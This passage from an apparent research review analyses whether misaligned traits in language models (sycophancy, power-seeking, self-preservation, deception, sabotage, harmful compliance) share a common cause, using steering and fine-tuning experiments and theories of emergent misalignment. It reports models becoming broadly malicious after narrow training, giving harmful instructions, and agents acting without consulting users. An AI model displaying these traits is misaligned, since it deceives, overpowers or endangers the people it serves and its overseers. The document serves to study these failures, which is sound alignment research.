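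If one cause produced all the behaviors, every off-diagonal entry would be a product a_i λ_j, and one pattern would account for the whole matrix apart from noise. One pattern did account for about 64% of the variance in all three models. In that pattern, behaviors such as taking initiative, giving examples and guiding a learner step by step went up together, while punchy writing and minimal answers went down. The closest thing to a common cause in these matrices is how much the model elaborates, not a disposition to behave badly.

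The pattern was still there when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, so it does not seem to come simply from the judge giving longer answers higher scores. It is harder to tell whether elaboration connects the behaviors inside the model or connects only the interventions. The more a direction lengthened the answers, the more strongly it followed the pattern (a rank correlation of 0.93 or 0.94). In answers without steering, the largest pattern in the same 67 scores accounted for only about 9–10% of the variance. A common cause should make the behaviors vary together even without steering, unless it hardly varies from one ordinary answer to the next. A simpler explanation is that prompts that call for initiative or examples also call for longer answers, so most of the directions include some elaboration. In that case, the steering was fat-handed, and much of the 64% comes from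 how the researchers made the directions.

### The two tests on the steering matrices

The remaining 36% is too large to ignore. When Ong and colleagues subtracted the elaboration pattern, 43–50% of the significant effects kept more than half their size, and 80–85% kept their sign. After putting the behaviors on a common scale, they also calculated an effective dimension of 4.6 to 4.9. A single cause would give 1, and shuffled data gave 23 to 26. The 67 behaviors therefore seem to have a handful of shared influences.

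The strongest effects in Gemma-3-4B allow a direct check of the matching products. Steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 and the use of examples by 0.92. With a single cause, steering towards clear policy explanations should therefore raise the use of examples by

1.09 × 0.92 / 0.90 = 1.11

At the predicted size, this would be the largest side effect in the matrix. But Ong and colleagues list the strongest effects down to 0.89, and this one is not among them, so it must be at least a fifth smaller than predicted. The failure is modest, but it occurs among behaviors that all follow the elaboration pattern closely, where a single cause is most likely to fit.

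In 18–26% of the pairs in which both effects were significant, the effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These results are unlikely to be noise, because a stricter test that required both effects to hold up confirmed all 39 opposite-sign pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 it could check in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

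A single cause can still produce effects with opposite signs, as in the earlier example of affectionate replies. Here, steering towards uncertainty might make the model add a brief disclaimer and say little else, which would directly raise disclosure but lower elaboration and thoroughness. We can call an intervention like this *reversed*.

If the behaviors share a single cause, reversed interventions would produce a recognizable pattern of signs. The product S_ij S_ji equals (a_i λ_i)(a_j λ_j), so S_ij and S_ji have opposite signs only when exactly one of the two interventions is reversed. Among any three behaviors, either none of the three pairs has opposite signs or exactly two do. A trio with one or three opposite pairs rules out a single cause, however large the direct effects are. If 10–15% of the interventions were reversed, and significant pairs occurred evenly across behaviors, 18–26%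 of the pairs would have opposite signs, as Ong and colleagues found. They did not count trios, but readers can do so from the three matrices they released.

Cosine similarity between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict that steering with A raises B while steering with B lowers A. In Ong and colleagues' data, it explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best refined version explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction, which developers sometimes use to check whether steering is safe, was a poor predictor of how refusal would change. So similar misalignment directions in two fine-tunes of a model don't show that the two kinds of training affect other behaviors in the same way.

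Steering towards thoroughness or initiative also only indirectly tests whether flattery, deception and power-seeking share a cause. No single explanation fit even the safety behaviors on the list. Elaboration explained about 41–43% of the squared size of the significant effects on four core safety behaviors in the Gemma models, and 60% in Qwen.

### Prompting and training for 24 traits

The second matrix includes more of the traits that worry safety researchers. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, self-preservation, narcissism, spitefulness, cooperation and claiming to be sentient. They induced each trait in up to four ways: with a system prompt, with eight examples in the prompt, by supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and by reinforcement learning with a judge's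 score for the trait as the reward. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 on each trait. Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to log-odds, which reduces the distortion near the ends of the scale, and divided by each trait's standard deviation, so a shift of 1 means one standard deviation. They excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the trait they were trying to induce had hardly changed.

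In the median run, the other traits shifted on average 0.27 times as much as the target. Runs that shifted the target more also shifted the other traits more (rank correlation 0.45), as we would expect if some runs moved a common cause further than others or simply taught the model more of everything.

The pattern of spillover depended on the method. If each trait's loading is a property of the model, then system prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should all produce spillover in the same proportions. But the same fine-tuning on the other two models best predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.71. System prompts (0.58) and reinforcement learning (0.42) for the same trait on the same model were worse predictors. Noise would lower all these correlations, since each run happened only once, but it doesn't explain why a different model predicts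 better than a different method. The models learned from the same 50 examples, so part of the similarity in their spillover may come from the examples.

Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, using all the successful runs for each model. They subtracted only the average effect of each method, whereas Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each training dataset. Subtracting only the method average keeps the differences between kinds of training that a common-cause test needs. Three factors explained about half of the variance.

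| Factor | Traits that rise with it | Traits that fall |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) | – |
| Care | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), caring about animals (0.59) | Punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44), neuroticism (−0.43) |
| Honesty and rules | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) | – |

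The numbers in brackets are loadings, and the factor names are only labels for the strongest loadings. All three factors appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92 between any two models. Flattery and power-seeking, two of the three behaviors in the running example, belong to the same factor. The battery doesn't test deception separately, and the closest trait it does test, honesty and humility, belongs to a different factor. Self-preservation fits none of the three factors, with a loading of only −0.07 on the one it matches best.

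This is good evidence against one disposition behind all 19 traits, and some evidence for a narrower one that connects flattery with grandiosity and the pursuit of power. But the number of factors is not very certain. A comparison with random data supported three factors in the Qwen models and four in Nemotron. When Hunter and colleagues kept only the supervised fine-tuning runs, at most 18 per model, it supported only one or two. The data also include the shift in each trained trait itself, which reflects direct effects of the training.

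### Generic drift

Fine-tuning can change many traits regardless of what it is meant to teach. Hunter and colleagues call this *drift*. They estimated it by averaging each trait's spillover across all the runs that targeted something else, and separately by training each model on three neutral datasets that were not meant to induce any trait. The table shows the shifts for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Trait | Average after training on other traits | After neutral training |
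|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Much of the spillover was of this kind. A trait's average spillover in other runs predicted its shift in a new run with a rank correlation of 0.58, without information on which trait the new run targeted. Neutral training gave 0.34. Across the 24 traits, Qwen3.5-9B's drift also closely followed the difference between the model and its pretrained version (correlation 0.88), so fine-tuning on almost anything seems to move the model back towards its state before assistant training.

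Drift can make the matching-products test pass or fail when it shouldn't. Suppose training affects power-seeking and sabotage only through drift, which adds 0.3 to power-seeking and subtracts 0.1 from sabotage in every run. The rows for flattery and deception training are then both (0.3, −0.1), and both products are −0.03. The test passes, although nothing about flattery or deception caused the shifts. The test can't distinguish drift from a common cause that every intervention moves by the same amount.

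Now suppose that there is also a real common cause, with the numbers from the earlier example.

| Trained on | Power-seeking | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Deception | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |

The products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the test fails even though there is a common cause. Subtracting the drift restores the original entries, and both products are 0.06 again. A matrix from fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without subtracting a good estimate of the drift.

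That estimate is hard to get. For the three traits in the table, the average over other runs in Qwen3.5-9B was three to five times as large as the effect of neutral training. Neutral training may underestimate drift because the trait datasets contain more extreme answers. Or the trait datasets may all shift a real common cause, in which case subtracting the average would remove part of what we are looking for.

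Some of Hunter and colleagues' results show the problem. Training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, averaged over the three models. Training on spitefulness raised the same two traits by 1.2 and 0.65. The products, 0.84 × 0.65 = 0.55 and 1.2 × 0.62 = 0.74, are fairly close given that each entry is an average of only three runs. But cooperation and spite are nearly opposites, so it would be strange if training on either one increased a disposition towards malice. Drift towards compliance probably explains part of the agreement. The examples may also have taught more than their labels suggest, since Hunter and colleagues say that no dataset isolates one trait.

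Drift may also explain why different fine-tunes can look alike internally. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on each of 24 traits and measured how its average activation moved. All 276 pairs of these movements had positive cosine similarity, even for traits that change behavior in opposite directions. A movement shared by all the traits made up about half the length of each. When the researchers removed it, the movements for opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs. Soligo and colleagues derived the misalignment directions they compared from misaligned and aligned answers within a single model, so this drift should mostly cancel there, but any comparison of a model before and after training has to account for it.

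### When the effect of A on B differs from the effect of B on A

If spillover were symmetric, researchers could train a model to be power-seeking, see which harmless traits changed with it, and then avoid training those traits. Hunter and colleagues tested for symmetry by predicting the effect of training trait A on trait B from the effect of training B on A. The predictions had a rank correlation with the measured spillover of only 0.18 under supervised fine-tuning, but 0.56 under reinforcement learning.

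Poor symmetry is not strong evidence against a common cause. A common cause makes the effect of changing A on B equal to the effect of changing B on A only if each intervention moves the cause in proportion to how strongly its target behavior responds to it. An intervention based on 50 written examples may not do that. Reinforcement learning may come closer, because it strengthens whatever raises the target's score, and raising the common cause is an effective way to do that only for behaviors that respond to it strongly. Drift would also make fine-tuning less symmetric, since it adds unrelated amounts to A and B. Hunter and colleagues didn't test either explanation for the asymmetry.

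Training on honesty and humility, for example, lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Both effects are negative, so the pair passes the sign test. A common cause could produce both numbers if honesty and humility responded to it only weakly.

Training on spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training on power-seeking, narcissism or resource acquisition changed spitefulness by 0.12, −0.05 and −0.17 respectively. These three effects are small and differ in sign, and with a single run per model they may well be noise. If they are zero, spitefulness has almost no loading on whatever these traits share, yet training on it still changes what they share. The spiteful examples may also contain contempt and domination, which would make the training fat-handed, meaning that it changes several traits directly. Or spite may cause the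 other traits without being caused by them, as in a network with one-way links. Hunter and colleagues instead place spitefulness downstream of traits such as narcissism and power-seeking, but then we would expect training on those traits to raise it.

The most surprising results for safety came from training harmless traits. Training a model to say that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest increase in a harmful trait from training a harmless one.

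### Five agentic traits and one choice

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* reports a smaller matrix, in which several traits seem to be a single trait. The study steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B towards five traits that matter when a model works as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference to the user. In each of 50 tasks, the model could run code, search the web, use files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its actions were requests for help.

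The table gives each effect in standard deviations, at the same steering strength for all five traits. It omits the deference scores, which are the autonomy scores with the sign reversed. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, and as deferential otherwise.

| Steered towards | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
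| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five directions raised autonomy, including the one for deference. The author concludes that there is one dominant axis of agency, a choice between asking and acting. This looks like a common cause with a positive loading on autonomy and a negative one on deference.

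The matching-products test supports that for some rows and not for others. In the first two columns, the products for the persistence and risk-taking rows nearly match, at 1.29 × 0.26 = 0.34 and 0.25 × 1.29 = 0.32. The products for the persistence and deference rows are far apart, at 1.29 × 0.75 = 0.97 and 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.13.

The difference is too large to be a small departure from proportionality, and the way autonomy is scored may explain it. A model that does nothing never asks the user anything, so it scores as autonomous. The persistence and risk-taking directions mostly stopped the model from asking, without significantly increasing its other actions. The autonomy direction made it both ask less and do more: requests for help fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, and other actions rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The autonomy score therefore combines at least two separate changes in behavior.

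Steering also changed what kind of action the model took. After steering towards autonomy, 48% of its actions were running code, which the unsteered model never did. Stronger steering towards tool use made 88% of its actions web searches. The single axis describes whether the model acts, and other differences between the directions determine which kind of action it takes.

The five directions were nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine similarity of 0.086, though most came from different layers, which makes them hard to compare. Different changes to the activations therefore led to a similar change in behavior. These changes may all affect one decision later in the model, as a common cause would require, or they may only produce the same outcome, because there are many ways to make a model stop asking for help.

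### Three behaviors that steering can separate

Sycophantic behaviors seem to have separate causes, whereas agentic behaviors seemed to share one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviors. *Sycophantic agreement* means repeating a user's false claim when the model knows the right answer, *genuine agreement* means repeating a true claim, and *sycophantic praise* means flattering the user. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that answers "You are brilliant" and then gives 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

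They computed a direction for each behavior from arithmetic problems and simple facts, varying whether the claim was true and whether the answer contained praise. Then they steered along each direction and measured all three behaviors. The table shows the results for two of their three models, in percentage points, averaged over the steered layers.

| Model | Steered behavior | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
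|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Each behavior changed mostly on its own, and in Qwen3-30B this was still true after the directions for the other two behaviors were removed. This result rules out the strictest version of a common cause, in which sycophantic agreement can change only if a general sycophancy changes too. Training away sycophantic agreement may therefore leave flattery in place, so flattery still needs to be tested.

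This result is weaker evidence against the looser version, in which each behavior also has a part of its own. The researchers made each direction as specific to one behavior as they could, and a change that specific would not spread to the other behaviors even if they shared a cause. They inserted praise into the answers and balanced it across true and false claims, so the resulting direction mainly captures whether an answer contains praise. If a model has a more general tendency to please that usually produces both behaviors, this contrast might not reveal it.

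Sycophantic agreement also began near zero, because the researchers used only questions that the model could answer correctly without a user's claim, so a small push towards it might not have shown. A harder test on a set of common misconceptions partly addresses this problem. Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers before any steering, and steering towards sycophantic agreement still affected that behavior 4.5 times as much as it affected genuine agreement. This set contained no praise, so it can't show whether more realistic flattery is separate.

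Comparing the directions across layers complicates the steering result. In early layers, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The two kinds of agreement may therefore begin as one signal and separate once the model has compared the claim with its stored knowledge. If so, whether they have a common cause depends on the layer.

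### The same target, different side effects

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) found that each row of a matrix, which is meant to show how changing one behavior affects the rest, also depends on how researchers make the change. They used five steering methods to make three small models refuse less, hallucinate less (in two senses) and show less bias (explicit and implicit). They then tested the models on 18 datasets covering topics such as sycophancy, morality and political opinions.

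*Entanglement* measures the side effects as the square root of the average squared change on every test outside the target. Making a model less likely to refuse usually made it more sycophantic, and reasoning scores hardly changed under any intervention. Other results varied widely by model and method. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved political opinions to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, two methods for reducing invented facts had opposite effects on whether the model contradicted the text it was given.

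Opposite side effects from steering the same target make it hard to interpret a single matrix as evidence of a common cause. If steering affected the other behaviors only through the target's cause, the choice of method shouldn't change the signs of those effects. More likely, the two steering directions contained different things besides the target. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so steering one moves others. Their entanglement score can't be used for the sign or matching-products tests, because squaring removes the signs and averaging hides the proportions, but their results for each dataset keep both.

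Siu and colleagues' normal procedure also reduced side effects by discarding any direction that changed the model's responses to harmless instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination. So the amount of spillover depends partly on how strictly researchers filter their directions, and a matrix made from carefully filtered directions will make the behaviors look more as if they have separate causes.

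### Comparison with human personality

If a model's traits are connected as human traits are, steering one should change the others in proportion to their correlations in people. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this with 16 subscales from seven psychological questionnaires that 272 Taiwanese students had answered. They found a direction in Llama 8B Instruct for each subscale, steered along it and recorded how the model's answers to all 16 changed.

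Before comparing the matrix with the students' correlations, the researchers subtracted each row's average and each column's average. Some subscales tend to move whatever the researchers steer, much like drift, and this subtraction removes that tendency. It would preserve a common-cause pattern, because subtracting the averages from a complete table of products a_i λ_j leaves another table of products, (a_i − ā)(λ_j − λ̄), where the bars mark averages.

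The correlation with the human data was 0.28 in one run (p = 0.009) and a non-significant 0.14 in another that used a different kind of direction and only nine steered subscales. Hsu and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and the results changed with the layer and the model. Hunter and colleagues found a similar correlation for fine-tuning. They had Claude Opus 5.5 predict spillover from known correlations between human traits, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the measured effects. The predictions were worst for traits with no clear human equivalent, such as self-preservation (−0.14). Correlations between human traits seem to predict only weakly which traits change together in a model, so it would be risky to assume that a model has a "dark" factor because some psychologists think people do.

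### Data for a proper test

Researchers could run these tests properly with 51 fine-tuned models, about half as many as Domingues and colleagues trained for EMERGE. They could choose eight bad behaviors with two different datasets each, train on each dataset three times, and add three runs on neutral data. With n behaviors, each trained and each measured, the matrix has n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, and a single-cause model describes them with 2n − 1 free parameters. That leaves one constraint for three behaviors, as before, but 41 for eight behaviors.

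The two datasets per behavior should differ in style and subject, to show whether the spillover comes from the behavior or from the examples. The repeated runs would show how much the entries vary by chance. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once, so when two products differ by a third, the difference could be noise or a failure of the common-cause model. Ong and colleagues can estimate noise from their 96 prompts, but they would need a second direction for each behavior, built from different prompts, to test whether the spillover depends on the prompts used to build the direction.

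The neutral runs would give a starting estimate of drift. A better approach is to fit the drift along with the common cause, using

S_ij = a_i λ_j + δ_j

where δ_j (delta) is the drift in behavior j, and to check the fitted drift against the neutral runs. The fit should leave out the diagonal, since those entries contain direct effects. Even then, a common cause that every intervention raises by the same amount would look exactly like drift. To separate them, the experiment also needs interventions that should lower the cause, such as training on honest answers. Drift would be much the same in those runs, whereas the shifts from a common cause should reverse.

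The choice of behaviors matters as much as the number of runs. Each behavior needs its own test questions and a definition that doesn't overlap with the others. Otherwise the matrix will contain pairs like autonomy and deference, which measure the same thing. Hunter and colleagues did part of this by scoring every reference answer on every trait and replacing questions that changed several traits at once. None of these matrices includes separate measures of deception, flattery and power-seeking with repeated training runs, so the common cause that would matter most for safety has not yet been tested this way.

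## Persona, eroded safety training or similarity to the training data

The cross-effect matrices show which behaviors change together, but not why training on one behavior changes another. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The model may infer from its training data what kind of character it is playing. Fine-tuning may weaken the effects of earlier safety training. Or the model may apply what it learned to prompts that resemble the training prompts. Domingues and colleagues call the question contested, partly because the rival explanations come from studies of different models and training setups.

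Erosion comes in two versions, so the table has four rows.

| Explanation | What training changes | What an intervention should show |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Which character the model plays | The same answers spread less if the request makes them innocent. Traits of one character rise together. |
| Eroded safety training | How much safety training still shapes the answers | Answers move towards those of the pretrained model. A model without safety training has little to lose. |
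| Persona-model collapse | How well the model keeps characters apart | All characters, good and bad, become cruder and less consistent. |
| Similarity | What the model does on prompts like the training prompts | Misalignment falls with distance from the training data. |

### Training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic, gives the fullest statement of the persona explanation. To predict text written by and about many kinds of people, a pretrained model has to represent what those people are like. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The researchers predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

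In the strictest version, training works like Bayesian updating. Suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being competent, 9% to it being careless and 1% to it being malicious. When users ask for ordinary code, a competent Assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 60%.

| Character | Before training | After one insecure answer | After two | After three |
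|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| Careless | 9% | 55% | 49% | 25% |
| Malicious | 1% | 18% | 49% | 75% |

If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, all three characters might write it 90% of the time. The answer is then no evidence for one character over another, so each character's probability stays the same. This explains why the classroom control and inoculation prompting reduce the spread. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches bullying, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

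A character is a common cause of its traits, but the persona explanation does not imply a single disposition. Careless and malicious characters have different traits, so training that favors one will produce a different profile from training that favors the other. In the terms of the earlier tests, each character adds another latent cause. OpenAI found that different training sets produced different mixtures of misbehavior, which fits the persona explanation but not a single cause.

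The persona explanation also covers cases that eroded safety training can't explain because they have nothing to do with safety. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were in the 19th century.

They consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong for the evidence and are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. They also warn of a streetlight effect. Representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers who look inside models may find too much support for the idea that fine-tuning reuses old characters.

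### Training on a character directly

If a hidden character causes the spread, examples of a character should spread further than examples of mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. For comparison, they used a dataset of plain wrong advice.

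Training on the evil answers caused far more misalignment on unrelated prompts than training on wrong advice, which caused almost none. Wrong advice lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while the evil answers barely changed them, so lost knowledge doesn't explain the misalignment. But the comparison was rather one-sided, because the evil dataset came from a prompt that asked for malice and the misalignment score measures malicious intent. The result mostly shows that malice learned on one subject appears on others.

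A second experiment is more informative about a common cause. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples that contained a trigger phrase and showed one of the three traits, mixed with 500 harmless examples without the trigger. When the trigger appeared in a new prompt, the trained trait rose sharply and the other two stayed low. A general disposition to misbehave should have raised all three. The result is consistent with either three separate characters or three separate habits.

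The traits were not entirely separate. Su and colleagues also requested harmful instructions with prompts written to suit each character. The original Qwen model never gave usable instructions. After training, the evil and hallucinating models each did so 81% of the time, and the sycophantic model did so 45% of the time. Some of the training did spread, since flattering a user and explaining how to do harm are different behaviors. Su and colleagues describe the evidence from their persona vectors as correlational and don't claim that character is the only latent variable.

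### Whether the model responds to intent

Nadaf contrasts the persona idea with a simpler one, which he calls accumulation. Weight changes that help with the narrow task may also affect other behaviors, and the spread is the sum of these side effects.

The two ideas lead to different predictions about spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects. Someone who gives bad advice only about medicine may just know little about medicine, but someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be a bad adviser. If training works as evidence about the speaker, spreading out the data should therefore increase misalignment. Nadaf found that it did, and the increase was larger than he could explain by adding the effects of separate training runs and allowing for the greater variety of the data.

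His other test gives the persona explanation less support. He calculated the first weight update from training on insecure code and the first from training on the classroom version, which has the same code but a different request. He then measured how far each update would shift the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. The insecure version caused a larger shift in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, so the implied intent had an effect before any training. But the difference was only about 7% of the shift that both versions shared, and by a related measure an update from harmless chat caused a larger shift than either.

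After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the classroom version 4.5% to 8.0%. This contradicts what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Nadaf used a much smaller model, in which insecure code causes little misalignment, so the comparison may be better evidence about the model than about the explanation. Still, intent was not the main influence in this experiment.

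The timing of misalignment is also a problem for the strict Bayesian version, in which the first few examples are the most informative. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, misalignment developed late in training, and only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across training runs. A strict cutoff for misalignment could hide an early change, but it is harder to explain why the same evidence didn't make the other ten models consistently misaligned.

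### Wearing away safety training

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that pretrained models can already produce harmful text, that instruction training suppresses it, and that fine-tuning on insecure code undoes the suppression rather than creating new behavior. He compared the pretrained and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a version fine-tuned on insecure code.

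The pretrained and insecure-code models gave similar, fairly high probabilities to the harmful answer "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me", while the instruction-trained model gave it a much lower one. Giordani also computed the direction from the pretrained model's activations to the instruction-trained model's. Along this direction, the insecure-code model was close to the instruction-trained model in early layers but drifted back towards the pretrained model in later layers.

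He measured that direction on insecure code, though, which the model had just learned to write. A pretrained model probably writes insecure code more readily than an instruction-trained one, so the drift could reflect coding habits rather than a general loss of safety. A second analysis found that a direction involved in toxic chat closely resembled one involved in insecure code, which does suggest that the two behaviors have something in common.

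Giordani also found evidence for the persona explanation. He compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the classroom version and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, although the code was the same. This looks much stronger than Nadaf's 7%, but Giordani subtracted the average gradient before comparing. Subtracting the average can make similar values look opposite. For example, 10 and 12 become −1 and 1. The two results may therefore describe the same small difference. Giordani does not claim that the gradients prove erosion.

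The best way to test whether fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding safety training is to fine-tune a model that has none. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training on incorrect answers, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. It had scored 7% on their misalignment test beforehand, but only because of a few narrow failures, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Loss of safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the model had learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have eroded that.

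A direct comparison with pretrained models also only partly supports erosion. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored misaligned models and their pretrained versions on the same questions. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the average scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained model's. Scores on individual questions correlated at about 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation. A model that had simply returned to its pretrained state would match those scores far more closely.

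One of Zhang and colleagues' training sets does support the erosion explanation. They trained one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum and another on the most downvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, the second more so. The popular answers are hardly evidence of a bad character, so some of the misalignment must come from fine-tuning itself. This agrees with Hunter and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on almost anything moved a model back towards its pretrained version.

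Vetter and colleagues found both kinds of change in their four open models. Misaligned training strengthened features linked to jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features linked to safety and to being an assistant. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features that caused misalignment, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If the Assistant is one character among many, weakening it may be the same change as strengthening another character.

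### Blurred characters

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Each model played 100 characters, including a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each.

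After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before training and 73% afterwards. The consistency of the answers, which Costa and Vicente measured as the inverse of how much repeated answers varied, fell by 75% on average across the four models. None of the models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed the same response format perfectly on a simple lookup task.

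But training on secure code had much of the same effect. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48% and reduced consistency by 60% on average, so most of the loss of consistency comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind, and insecure code adds a smaller effect. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after insecure-code training, mainly in the last layers. At the final layer, the effective number of directions was 10.5% lower than in the original model. Averaged over all layers, however, the difference from the secure-code model was only about half a percentage point, with one training run for each.

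Their results challenge a simple persona explanation. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. The insecure-code models, answering without a role, mostly kept these and their other ratings high. But a deceitful character might also claim to care about fairness, so the questionnaire can't rule out such a persona.

Collapse alone doesn't explain why the answers are malicious rather than just crude and erratic. Costa and Vicente suggest that the model's notions of "assistant", "helpful" and harmful behavior blur together, and they accept that this can happen alongside a shift to a darker character. They propose fine-tuning on harmful data while penalizing any change in how the model answers questionnaires in character, which could separate the two explanations. If the model still became malicious, collapse would not be the cause. Blocking a persona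 direction during training follows the same logic.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues treat emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization and reject talk of evil personas. Before fine-tuning each model, they recorded its activations on 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They also averaged the activations for the training prompts. A question's distance is one minus the cosine similarity between its activations and that average.

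After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the questions nearest the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the nearby questions would not get more harmful answers from just any model.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages, which removes most of the noise. They also reported the best layer for each setting, although the pattern held across many layers. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training data, which could explain part of the correlation.

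They also measured how much misalignment their reformatted datasets caused. These included bad medical advice rewritten as code for checking whether someone may donate blood, and insecure code rewritten as advice about programming. Misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5% in the models trained on the code versions. This fits the similarity explanation, because the test questions ask for advice. It also fits the persona explanation fairly well, because the format changes what an example implies about the character. Someone who tells a blood donor something false seems worse than someone who writes a faulty function, which could easily be a mistake.

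Li and colleagues' main evidence against the persona explanation is a comparison with models told to be evil in a system prompt. The table shows how harmfulness correlated with distance from the insecure-code data on a wider set of questions.

| Model | After insecure-code training | With an evil system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
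| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | 0.69 |

The average for evil prompts is −0.08, but the evil prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning in Olmo and the opposite pattern in Gemma. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not switch a model to one evil character that it plays everywhere. It is weak evidence against personas in general, because a system prompt is present in every conversation, while a character learned in training might appear only in some.

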